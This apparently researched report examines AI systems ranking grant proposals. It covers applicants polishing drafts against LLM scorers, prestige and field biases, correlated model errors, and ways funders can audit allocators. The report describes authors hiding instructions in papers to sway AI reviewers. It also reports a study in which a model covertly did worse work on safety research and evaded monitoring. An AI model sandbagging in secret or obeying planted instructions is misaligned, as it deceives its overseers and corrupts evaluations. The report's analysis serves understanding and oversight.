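These results don't show that LLMs helped anyone win funding. Researchers may use LLMs more for safe, well-defined projects, which the NIH might have preferred anyway. The extra papers are also evidence against the idea that LLMs merely disguised weak projects. And since the NIH relies on human panels, the study provides little evidence about how AI reviewers would treat the same proposals.

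### Hidden instructions

Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers to manipulate AI reviewers. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted one such paper. Its authors had confirmed inserting the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

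Baumann and colleagues report that most conferences forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers and reject papers that contain them. Hiding instructions is the easiest kind of gaming to punish because authors have no honest reason to do it, whereas polishing a paper with an LLM usually breaks no rules. Outsiders can search published papers for hidden text, but rejected proposals are confidential, so funders would have to check those themselves.

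A funder that bans AI reviewing may still need to make these checks. ICML, another machine learning conference, assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited LLMs, and they agreed to it. Baumann and colleagues report that the conference still flagged about 1% of all its reviews for breaking the rule.

### How this differs from skilled grant writing

Applicants have always tried to write what reviewers want to read, and many get help from colleagues or professional grant writers. But they rarely know who will review a proposal, and they can't ask that person to score a hundred drafts. An applicant with access to the funder's LLM, or a similar one, can test thousands. At the price the Oak Ridge researchers paid per AI comparison, a thousand comparisons would cost less than $5.

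The table shows what this could do for an average proposal if scores follow a bell curve, rivals submit their first drafts, and the standard deviation of scores across different wordings of the same proposal is half the standard deviation between proposals.

| Versions tested | Average gain from choosing the best (standard deviations) | Share of rivals it would outscore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
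| 10 | 0.8 | 78% |
| 100 | 1.3 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 95% |

The real effect of wording could be much smaller. Hatzel and colleagues got only modest gains from ten rounds of editing, even though the same model did the editing and the reviewing. But the AI system for telescope proposals described earlier accepted almost all proposals after revising them once, so the effect probably varies a lot between systems.

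Random variation in LLM scores gives funders some protection, because a draft that scored well by luck may not do so again. When Hatzel and colleagues had four models score each paper three times, the three scores were not all the same for about 40% of papers. Applicants can get around this by averaging several scores for each draft. If the funder also averages repeated scores, as Thelwall and colleagues did, its ranking becomes more reliable but easier to predict. Pairwise ranking is somewhat harder to test drafts against because applicants don't have their rivals' proposals, though they can compare their own drafts.

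Baumann and colleagues add that human reviewers differ in their weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may fail on another. LLMs have many weaknesses in common, and if a funder uses one model for every proposal, the same trick could work throughout the competition.

### Applicants who write in a second language

Polishing proposals with LLMs can also make a competition fairer. An experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, found preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate the same research lower when its English seems non-native. LLMs can remove much of this disadvantage at almost no cost.

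If they do, scores will become more accurate. Suppose that differences in fluency unrelated to quality account for a fifth of the variance in scores. Removing them would raise the correlation in the earlier example from 0.26 to 0.29, and the average quality of the top 5% from 0.54 to 0.60.

The benefit of better English may be greater with human reviewers than with AI. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared versions of each paper with features of native and non-native English, and none of the six LLM reviewers significantly preferred either. However, both versions were grammatical, so LLMs might still mark down a draft with many mistakes. This is a strong argument for letting applicants use LLMs to correct their English, but a much weaker one for a system that rewards whoever tests the most drafts.

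### What funders could do about it

The NIH said in July 2025 that it won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. Such a rule is hard to apply because the same tool can correct grammar or write the whole proposal. RoRI reports that Rees and Wilsdon think a clampdown on applicants' use of AI would probably be impossible to enforce.

Keeping the AI model secret, or changing it for each call for proposals, would make rehearsal less precise but wouldn't prevent it, because different models give high scores to similar kinds of writing. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reports that superficial rewording can raise scores even when the author doesn't know which model will review the paper. Secrecy also makes it harder for applicants and outside researchers to find the system's mistakes, which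 is why Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish their models and instructions. Changing models makes scores from different calls no longer comparable. The six LLMs that Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested gave much the same papers average scores ranging from about 3.6 to 8.0.

Interviews test whether applicants understand their own plans, which is hard to fake with polished text, but they take a lot of time. If three people interviewed each of UKRI's 19,082 applicants in 2025–26 for half an hour, they would spend about 3,800 working days between them on the interviews alone. Funders therefore usually interview only a shortlist, which doesn't help good proposals that lost their place to more polished ones. Interviews also reveal who the applicants are and can bring back the disadvantage of working in a second language.

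Rees and Wilsdon would rely less on the written proposal and more on applicants' track records, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. They suggest that AI could check whether an applicant's record supports the claims in the application. A record is harder to fake than a proposal because it takes years to build. They accept, however, that this approach could concentrate money on people who have already succeeded.

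Limits on the number of applications help with the rising volume but do little about polish, because someone who can submit only one proposal has more reason to perfect it.

Shorter forms save honest applicants time and may let people read every proposal, which would remove the need for AI triage. But a short text gives reviewers less evidence. If an LLM still scores the proposals, a shorter form could also make gaming easier, because an applicant can test many more versions of one page than of twenty.

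A funder can also give the AI score less weight. If it is one of four equally weighted scores, a proposal that gains one point on it from polishing raises its average by only a quarter of a point.

A funder could also draw lots, since polish can't help a proposal once it is in the draw. In the worked example, drawing winners from the top-scoring 20% instead of taking the top 5% would reduce the winners' average quality from 0.54 to 0.36 standard deviations above the mean. With uneven polish, it would fall from 0.38 to 0.26, so the draw lowers quality less when applicants are gaming the scores. Applicants would still have a reason to polish their proposals to reach the top 20%.

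## Which people and ideas would an AI allocator favour?

An AI allocator can favour some applicants over others even when nobody tries to manipulate it. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that show an LLM the same text several times, changing only one detail about the author. Any consistent difference in scores must come from that detail. Most of these experiments use papers, because proposals are usually confidential.

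### The same paper from a different university

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) attributed each of 252 papers submitted to the ICLR conference to eight highly ranked and eight low-ranked universities in turn. All nine LLMs tested favoured the highly ranked universities. The table shows four of the models' results for papers that ICLR had rejected.

| LLM | Highly ranked university scored higher | Low-ranked university scored higher | Same score |
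|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| QwQ 32B | 22% | 10% | 68% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 16% | 7% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 1% | 95% |

Ties are common because the scores are whole numbers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also calculated a finer score for some models by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the LLM gave each one. For accepted papers, this reduced Ministral 8B's ties from 94% to 5%. The highly ranked university then came out ahead 69% of the time and the low-ranked one 27%. Averaging repeated scores, as Thelwall and colleagues did with UKRI proposals, also separates proposals that would otherwise tie, so a bias too small to change most single scores could still decide which proposal ranks higher.

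In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the size of the bias, which counting wins doesn't show. They used GPT-4o-mini and ten articles from *PNAS*, a leading journal. They combined 40 invented names with four American universities and had the model assess every combination 50 times. A paper from Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus, scored 1.0% lower than the same paper from Harvard or Stanford when the model acted as a journal editor, and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer.

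A 1% penalty could matter in a grant competition because LLM scores are closely bunched. If the scores follow a bell curve and vary as little as Gemma's did in one UKRI call, taking 1% off an applicant's score would cut their chance of finishing in the top 5% from 5% to about 3.5%.

Neither experiment included human reviewers, so neither can show that LLMs are more biased than people. Human reviewers evidently respond to prestige too. Howell and colleagues describe a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' identities lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top institutions.

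Bias of this kind will be harder to recognise in grant reviews, where an applicant's university can be evidence of the equipment and support available. One review by Gemini included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". That is irrelevant to a completed study but would look reasonable in a review of a proposal. The same applies to track records. Depending on the model, the same paper scored higher when attributed to an author with 100 publications at top venues than to an author with none in roughly 20–50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. If funders give track records more weight, as Rees and Wilsdon suggest, they will need to decide how much of this advantage they want.

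An LLM may recognise applicants even when their names are hidden. Howell and colleagues recommend hiding identities, and argue that this should work better with LLMs than with people because an LLM sees only the text it receives. But while they were preparing their study, GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten papers, because the titles and authors had appeared in its training data. They had to alter titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers. A proposal is confidential, but it usually builds on the applicant's published work, which the model may have seen in training.

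### Gender, language and field

LLMs showed less bias by gender and race. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, neither changed any outcome by more than 0.3% on average. GPT-4o-mini scored women very slightly lower in that experiment, but Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that it favoured women more often than men.

An average near zero can still hide a bias against a smaller group. In GPT-4o-mini's recommendations to reject, the gap between women and men was 1.6 percentage points worse for women at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones. Howell's team also had a related model, GPT-4.1 nano, invent CVs for the same names. It gave tenure to 55% of the men and 31% of the women, compared with 54% and 41% among full-time American academics. These assumptions barely affected scores for finished papers, but they might matter more if a funder asked an LLM to judge an applicant's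 ability.

Applicants who write in a second language may do better with AI reviewers than with human ones. Human reviewers seem to mark down non-native English, while the LLMs tested in *Style over Substance?* did not. Thelwall and Kurt (2024) found some support for this in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, where they had GPT-4o-mini score the titles and abstracts of 117,650 journal articles from 26 fields. Authors in English-speaking countries had no clear overall advantage, although articles from India tended to score lower than those from other leading research countries.

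Thelwall and Kurt found large differences in scores between fields. Biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics scored highest, and veterinary research lowest. A funder that put all fields in one AI ranking could therefore move money from animal health to biochemistry without deciding to. Ranking each field separately would prevent this.

Articles with longer abstracts also scored higher in all 26 fields. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that adding words raises a score. Better journals may allow longer abstracts. Together, an article's year, its length and the first author's country explained only about 12% of the variation in scores within a field.

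### The checks la Caixa published

Before its trial, la Caixa checked its reviewers' past decisions for bias by gender and geography. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report no evidence of systematic bias. This offers some reassurance about the scores used to train the models, but RoRI warns that equal success rates can hide unequal treatment.

The check did not cover the models' own decisions. The models see no personal details, but half of the racial gap in scores at the NIH remained after staff blacked out such details. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues suggest asking whether the tool flags a disproportionate share of proposals led by women, but their article gives no figures for this.

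A single funding round would reveal only a large bias. Women made up 36% of applicants in RoRI's study. If their share was the same among la Caixa's 493 applications in 2023, the foundation could reliably detect a bias only if the tool flagged about 27% of women's proposals and 16% of men's. Pooling the three rounds for which figures are published would reduce the detectable gap from about 11 percentage points to between five and six.

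### Learning from past winners

An AI system that learns from a funder's earlier choices can preserve the preferences behind them. Suppose a funder receives equal numbers of proposals on familiar and unfamiliar topics, and the two groups are equally good. Past reviewers, however, scored the familiar topics 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the funder supports the top 5%, familiar topics win about 60% of the awards. A system that learns to predict those scores will produce the same 60%. The new awards then enter its training data as further evidence that familiar topics do better.

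So far, the gap persists without growing, but it can grow because grants also improve the winners' next proposals. Trattner and LaRosa imagine a researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, and who has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news industry. A rival proposes to study an English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the rival's project more feasible. But if panels always choose the more feasible project, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. If advantages like this doubled the gap in scores, familiar topics would win about 70% of the awards.

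Human panels also create this feedback loop, but an AI system can strengthen it by learning from its own rejections. La Caixa's system would do this if the foundation trained it on removed proposals as examples of poor ones.

Training on project results instead of scores wouldn't break the loop, because only funded projects have results. The system can learn that it overrated a topic when funded projects disappoint, but if it underrates a topic, no projects are funded and it gets no evidence of its mistake. Self-driving laboratories partly avoid this problem by scoring experiments higher when their results are uncertain. A ranking of grant proposals does this only if the funder designs it that way.

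### Is AI more conservative than a panel?

La Caixa's trial doesn't show that AI penalises new ideas more than people do. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues told their human readers that the models may flag good proposals that are "too special or innovative with respect to previous projects". But the software flagged one of the two unusual winners, while the human readers would have rejected both. In Boudreau's experiment, human panels also penalised novelty.

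The evidence on general-purpose LLMs is indirect. Thelwall and Kurt found that GPT-4o-mini's average scores for articles rose between successive sample years in 101 of 104 comparisons, although they didn't normally tell the model when an article had appeared. The model therefore had no general preference for older work. But a current topic may already be well established. By 2023 thousands of papers covered topics that had been rare in 2003, and an LLM trained on those papers could recognise such topics as important. It would have no such help with an idea that hardly anyone had written about. When judging student proposals, LLMs also agreed with humans less on novelty than on clarity.

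This evidence makes it plausible that AI systems undervalue unusual ideas, especially systems trained on a single programme's past scores, but it doesn't show that they do so more than human panels. A fairer test would be to give LLMs the proposals from Boudreau's experiment and compare their penalty for novelty with the experts'.

An AI allocator could be worse for unusual ideas than human panels, even if it were no more conservative than the average panel. Panels differ, so an applicant rejected by one may find another more sympathetic, but would lose that chance if the same AI judged every application.

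### The same mistake at every funder

Suppose each of three funders has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good proposal. If they err independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If all three use the same AI system in the same way, their mistakes are identical and the chance is 30%. The table adds two cases in between, which assume that errors follow a bell curve.

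| Correlation between funders' errors | Rejected by all of three funders | Rejected by all of ten funders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.3 | 7% | 0.5% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8% |
| 1 (identical) | 30% | 30% |

Human panels are not fully independent either, since reviewers share fashions and prejudices. The question is how much more alike AI systems are.

Using different LLMs would help only as far as their errors differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this similarity may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others, which the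 paper's measure doesn't account for.

Letting models vote may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 LLMs answered 84% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 91% correctly. The vote did worse even though at least one model had the right answer to 98% of the questions.

Grant scores have no answer key, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. If the experts' average score counts as correct, c is the correlation between two LLMs, and a is each LLM's correlation with the experts, then

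correlation between errors = (c − a²) / (1 − a²)

*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* reports an average c of 0.34 and an average a of 0.22 for medium-sized models on the Swedish fellowship data, which gives about 0.3. The same calculation gives roughly 0.75 for the three commercial models that scored abstracts for a children's hospital, though that study measured agreement differently. Funders that move to stronger models may therefore get less variety than they expected from buying from different companies.

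### Could sharing a better system make decisions worse?

Shared mistakes harm the applicants who suffer them, and Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that such mistakes can also lower the overall quality of decisions. In their model, two employers hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each employer can use its own ranking or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of the algorithm's accuracy at which each employer does best to use it, even though the two would together hire better people if both used their own rankings.

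For example, two funders can each support one of three proposals, only one of which is good. Each funder's panel has a 50% chance of ranking the good proposal first, and a 25% chance each of ranking it second or third. The funder that chooses first therefore picks it 50% of the time. If the first funder misses it, the second funder's panel, which ranks the proposals independently, picks it from the remaining two 62.5% of the time. Together, they fund the good proposal 81% of the time.

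Now suppose both funders use an AI system that ranks the good proposal first 60% of the time. If the first funder misses it, the second takes the next proposal on the same list, which is the good one only half the time. Their combined success rate is 60% plus 20%, or 80%. Each funder would still do worse if it alone went back to its panel.

The loss is small and disappears once the AI system ranks the good proposal first more than 62.5% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that sharing an algorithm doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models, though it leaves other models of shared algorithms for future work.

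Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen LLM to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had picked at random. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable. Accuracy can still matter more than variety. In a second simulation, the newest LLMs produced the best hires of the LLM-based methods, even though their errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models.

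When employers shared one LLM, applicants also gained less from applying everywhere. Those who sent 30 applications were about twice as likely to get a job as those who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked people at random. This effect might help funders who receive too many applications, but only because a rejected applicant would have little chance elsewhere.

### When the system has leanings of its own

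Some biases could come from how a company builds its model. Thelwall and colleagues warn that the political priorities of an LLM's creators could influence funding for sensitive subjects, such as research on gender identity. If many funders used that LLM, a change made by one company could affect a subject's chances of funding from all of them.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on November 4, 2026, provides evidence that a model can treat research differently depending on its purpose. On matched coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research to make AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this. The gap grew during training and was associated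 with ethical doubts the model expressed, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This does not show that GPT-6 Astra would rank safety proposals lower, because carrying out a task differs from judging a plan. OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. An ordinary safety proposal might not raise such objections. The result may not apply to other systems, since an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

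It does give funders a reason to test for such a bias, because it would be hard to notice in a ranking. A slightly low score looks like an ordinary judgement, whereas people can see when code is unfinished. With scores as closely bunched as Gemma's, a penalty of a tenth of a point would more than halve a proposal's chance of reaching the top 5%. Researchers could look for such a penalty by describing the same project as safety research in one version and capabilities research in another, just as they swapped the names of universities.

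Using AI to rank research on AI also creates a conflict of interest. A funder wouldn't ask a company's employees to score a proposal to expose flaws in that company's products, and using the company's model raises a similar concern. The model could be biased even without any wish to protect itself. Kim and colleagues found that LLMs marking other models' answers overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they counted shared mistakes as correct. An LLM might similarly underrate a proposal to study an error it makes itself.

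Using another company's model would remove the most direct conflict but not the errors that the models share. This problem has already arisen. CRANE's call invited proposals on keeping meaningful human control over AI, and AI rejected half of the applications CRANE received.

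## How could anyone check an AI allocator's decisions?

A bias of a tenth of a point can't be seen in any single score, so funders have to test an AI allocator on many proposals rather than read its reviews one at a time. The cheapest test compares the AI's choices with past decisions and takes a few days. The most informative test requires funding proposals that the AI would reject.

### Agreement with past decisions

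Most published tests compare an AI allocator's decisions with past human ones, which is a good way to expose a bad system before it harms anyone. The LLM that Nagarajappa and colleagues tested dropped more than half of the proposals an Indian committee had selected, without harming any applicant.

A funder also needs to know how much agreement to expect. Sorrell and colleagues (2018), whose study Wang describes, examined 1,561 outside reviews of 280 applications. When the funding board had approved only one of two applications, a single reviewer's score favoured that one 62% of the time, and the average of all the reviewers' scores favoured it 75% of the time. An AI allocator that reached 62% on the same applications would have done slightly better than one reviewer, because the board had presumably read the reviews, which could have influenced its decisions, but had not read the AI's assessments.

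Matching some past decisions also matters more than matching others. Graves and colleagues (2011) simulated redrawing the reviewers of 2,705 Australian grant applications many times. Of the 620 funded applications, about 250 won every time, and the other 370 (59%) lost in some redraws. An AI system that rejects one of the 250 has probably made a mistake, while a disagreement over one of the 370 may be due to chance. Funders that keep individual reviewers' scores could count the two kinds of disagreement separately.

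Staff can also produce agreement by adjusting the instructions until the AI matches the 2024 decisions. That match is weak evidence that the AI will match the 2025 decisions, so the final test has to use a call for proposals that nobody used for tuning.

### Running the same proposals again

A funder can check whether an AI allocator is consistent without knowing which proposals are good. The funder submits the same proposals several times and measures how much the scores vary.

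Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested three ways of using an LLM to review proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. All three used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. In the first, the LLM read the whole proposal at once and returned comments and a score from 1 to 6. In the second, it reviewed four groups of sections separately, such as those on costs or on the team. The third, called a "Council of Personas", imitated a panel. Five copies of the LLM took roles such as cost analyst or methodological sceptic, wrote reviews and ranked one another's, and a chair combined the results.

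The table shows the reliability of a single run, which is the share of variation in scores that came from differences between documents and not from rerunning the software. The last column estimates what share of one run's top fifth of proposals would also be in another run's top fifth, if scores follow a bell curve. Random selection would give 20%.

| Review method | Reliability of one run | Top fifth shared by two runs |
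|---|---|---|
| Whole proposal at once | 0.14 | 26% |
| Section by section | 0.50 | 44% |
| Council of Personas | 0.11 | 24% |

These reliabilities are probably lower than a funder would see, because most of the documents were slightly altered versions of the same six proposals. That similarity doesn't affect how much a single document's score varied between runs. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.9 points for the whole-proposal and council methods and 0.7 for the section-by-section method. Human reviewers' scores in two of the UKRI calls described earlier varied by 0.8 to 0.9 points across all proposals, so rerunning the software on one proposal changed its score about as much as switching to a different proposal and a different reviewer.

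Averaging scores over repeated runs is an easy way to make them more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the section-by-section method would need three runs to reach a reliability of 0.75, and the whole-proposal method would need 19. But a consistent ranking can still be worthless. For example, software that ranked proposals by title length would produce the same ranking every time without measuring their quality.

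### Planting faults in sound proposals

To test whether the LLM noticed faults that mattered, Thorne and colleagues planted 42 faults of six kinds, one at a time, in six real proposals from their university's computer science school. Three other LLMs then decided by majority whether each review had criticised the planted fault or an obvious consequence of it. A person also checked 50 of these cases, and two of the three LLM judges agreed with the person on all 50.

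The reviews caught 21% of the faults. The table breaks this down, counting a partial catch as half.

| Kind of fault | Example | Whole proposal | Section by section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | Changed aims in the call | 36% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | Inflated budget | 27% | 39% | 31% |
| Timeline | Too much work in too little time | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 5% | 32% | 4% |
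| Team | Key people removed | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Clarity | Vague methods | 1% | 15% | 3% |

The best row is weaker than it looks, because Thorne and colleagues planted those faults in the funder's call document rather than in the proposal. Many calls are public, so the LLM may have learned what they normally contain and detected the changes that way. None of the methods detected the deletion of acronym explanations, perhaps because an LLM can usually guess what an acronym means. That failure matters less than the one in the row above, where the project had lost the people able to carry it out. A funder would want to know that, and the reviews missed it about nine times in ten.

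It's hard to say how bad these figures are. Thorne and colleagues didn't ask human reviewers to find the same faults, and people might have missed many of them too. A newer, larger model would probably catch more. But some of the faults were cruder than anything a real applicant would submit, which is why Thorne and colleagues regard their detection rates as upper bounds.

The section-by-section method was also much harsher. About 48% of its comments were negative, compared with 17% of human reviewers' comments, and its scores were about 1.2 points lower than those of the other two methods. A review that criticizes everything will identify some planted faults by chance. A careful test would therefore count how often the same criticism appears in the software's reviews of the proposal without the fault.

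Proposals are ranked by score, so a fault noted in the comments affects funding only if it also lowers the score. If scores vary by 0.9 points between runs, a tester needs about 50 runs of each version of a proposal to detect a half-point drop reliably, which is practical with software but impossible with human reviewers.

The same method can test for bias, as in the experiments that swapped universities' names. Its main limit is that it finds only the problems somebody thought to plant. It also tests whether the AI notices weaknesses, but funders worry most that the AI will fail to see that an unusual proposal is good.

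### Shadow runs on live calls

In a shadow run, the AI scores the proposals in a live funding call while people decide as usual, without seeing its scores. The proposals are new, so the AI can't have read about their results. The funder can then count how many awards would have gone to different applicants and see who would have lost them. La Caixa's 2022 trial worked this way and showed that the foundation's tool would have removed a winning proposal.

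Stanford Impact Labs made this comparison less clear by showing decision-makers the AI's reports before they had settled the shortlist. The decision-makers could have written one shortlist before reading the reports and another afterwards, which would also have shown whether the reports added anything.

The changes are harder to interpret than to count. Stanford Impact Labs suspected that its AI would affect some fields or methods more than others, but found it very hard to tell bias from better judgement. A shadow run also can't show how people will behave once the scores affect decisions. Applicants will write for the software, and panellists may defer to it.

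### Full review for a random few

Once an AI allocator is in use, people no longer judge the proposals it rejects, so its errors there go unseen. A funder can catch some of these errors with an audit sample, picking proposals at random and giving them full human review regardless of the AI's decision. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, recommends regular checks of this kind. In its example, staff sort a sample of proposals by topic and compare the result with the AI's, but the same idea applies to rejections. CRANE's promised second look at every application would be an audit of this kind.

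Small audits can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an AI system rejects 1,000 proposals, and reviewers reread 100 of them and find none worth funding. The true share worth funding could still be as high as 3%, or 30 proposals. Lowering that limit to 1% would require rereading about 300 and still finding none. La Caixa removed only 76 proposals in 2025, so an audit of 100 would have sent them all back to full review and eliminated the saving.

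The reviewers mustn't know what the AI decided, so the funder should give them a mix of proposals that the AI rejected and proposals that it passed. The funder can then compare the two groups. If reviewers would fund 5% of each, the AI is selecting no better than chance. The reviews can also serve as training data, since they supply scores that the rejected proposals would otherwise lack.

An audit sample can't catch a mistake that the reviewers share with the software. If both score research on community health too low, the audit will find that the software is working well.

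### Why results can flatter a bad allocator

Results can't fully settle whether the AI or the reviewers were right, because only funded projects have results and the allocator decides which projects those are. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this as the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses their example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have turned up for trial. A similar problem arose in medicine decades ago. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes (1983) dealt with diagnostic tests whose measured accuracy is distorted because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

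Suppose an AI allocator funds 100 of 1,000 proposals, and 20 of the funded projects succeed. If 10% of the rejected projects would also have succeeded, the AI has chosen well. If 30% would have, the funder would have done better to draw lots. The funder can't tell from its records which is true, because they don't show how the rejected projects would have turned out.

Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection without an experiment. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions for a full correction. The records must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. Panels usually fail the first condition because members know things about applicants that nobody writes down. An AI system that decided alone could meet it, since the funder can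 store everything the system read. But an AI system that used a fixed cutoff would fail the second condition, because proposals below the cutoff have no chance of selection.

### Funding some proposals that the AI would reject

A funder can meet both conditions by giving every proposal a known chance of winning. Then it weights each result by one over that chance:

estimated successes if every proposal were funded = sum of (result / chance of funding)

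The sum covers the funded projects, and each project's result is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. A funded project that had a one in eight chance of being drawn represents itself and seven similar projects that were not drawn.

In this invented example, the funder supports all 20 of the AI's top choices and draws 10 of the 80 proposals it would have rejected.

| | Proposals | Chance of funding | Funded | Successes | Weight | Estimated successes if all were funded |
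|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's top choices | 20 | 1 | 20 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| AI's rejections | 80 | 1/8 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 16 |

The estimate is 22 successes among all 100 proposals, so 20 drawn at random would have produced about 4.4 successes, compared with six from the AI's choices. Without the weights, the funder would have counted eight successes in 30 projects and estimated the average proposal's chance of success at 27% instead of 22%.

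Evaluators can also use the same data to judge a list that nobody followed. Suppose the panel's top 20 included 12 proposals the AI chose and eight it rejected. Four of the 12 succeeded. The draw funded one of the eight, and that project also succeeded. Weighting counts it as eight successes, so the panel's list gets an estimated 4 + 8 = 12 successes, twice as many as the AI's. If that project had failed, the estimate would have been four. Weighting removes the bias, but it makes estimates from small samples very noisy.

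Random awards sacrifice some successes. If the AI's next ten choices had succeeded at the same rate as its first 20, they would have produced one more success than this draw did. A funder can reduce the loss by giving proposals near the funding line a better chance than those that look hopeless, as long as it records each proposal's chance. It should exclude unsafe proposals from the draw, though the results then won't show how well the AI judges them.

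### How many awards an audit takes

Suppose 20% of the projects an AI chooses succeed, against 10% of those it would reject. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of projects needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.2, this is 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 projects in each group. Smaller differences need far larger groups, and telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 projects in each.

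Few funders would give half their awards to proposals that the AI would reject. If a tenth go to them, the audit needs about 850 awards, 85 of them for rejected proposals. The table shows how long each design would take. The Australian figure is based on the funding round that Graves and colleagues studied and assumes one round a year. The NIH figure is a yearly average, based on the 6,873 grants over thirty years that Wang mentions.

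| Funder | Awards a year | Time to make 400 awards, half by lot | Time to make 850 awards, a tenth by lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKRI | 3,567 | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| Australian funder | 620 | 8 months | 16 months |
| NIH heart, lung and blood institute | about 230 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| La Caixa's biomedical programme | 34 | 12 years | 25 years |

The audit time for UKRI is so short only because the table pools all its calls. Pooling could hide differences between fields, since an AI allocator may judge chemistry well and history badly. For a single programme like la Caixa's, the audit is impractical unless several funders share a design.

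Such an audit takes eight years if a three-year grant is followed by five years of collecting outputs. A funder reporting one in December 2026 would have made the awards in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The data could still be used, because the weights depend only on each proposal's chance of being funded at the time, and the funder could have a new model score the old proposals. But the new model's training data may include the resulting papers, so its scores could reflect which projects had worked. At a beamline, where results arrive within weeks, the audit might take only a few cycles.

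In *Silicon Reviewers*, Renganathan, Mumtaz and Nagaraj call experiments on live funding expensive and ethically fraught. They propose to train AI agents on past evaluations to behave like expert panels, check the agents against real decisions, and then test new funding rules on the simulated panels. This could show how a rule would change who wins, but not whether the winners' research would be better, because the past evaluations contain no results for rejected projects.

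Funders seem to have overlooked a cheaper option, which is to have an AI system score proposals that are then chosen by lottery, without letting the scores affect the draw. Some funders already draw lots among proposals above a quality threshold, including the European Research Council, according to *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. The British Academy made 244 small grants by lot in its 2025–26 round. Splitting that many winners at their median AI score would give 122 in each half, so two rounds would supply the 200 per group. Nobody would have to fund a proposal they thought was bad. The test would cover only proposals that had passed the threshold, but those are the ones that panels find hardest to rank.

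### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor should be able to rerun the decision on any rejected proposal. That requires the exact version of the model, the instructions it received, its settings and every raw score, including those the funder combined into an average. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend recording each change to the model and its data, so that old decisions still make sense after an update. Rerunning a decision is easier with an open-weight model because the funder can keep a copy, whereas a company that sells access to a model can change or withdraw it.

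The log should also contain the text as the model received it. Thorne and colleagues found that proposals often present their timetables as images, which the researchers had to convert into text tables before the LLM could use them. If a funder's software drops these images, the AI will judge the proposal without its timetable.

Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that simple keyword rules are easier to audit than an LLM, since staff can trace each rejection to particular words. That is an advantage, but applicants can learn exactly what to write from a published list of keywords.

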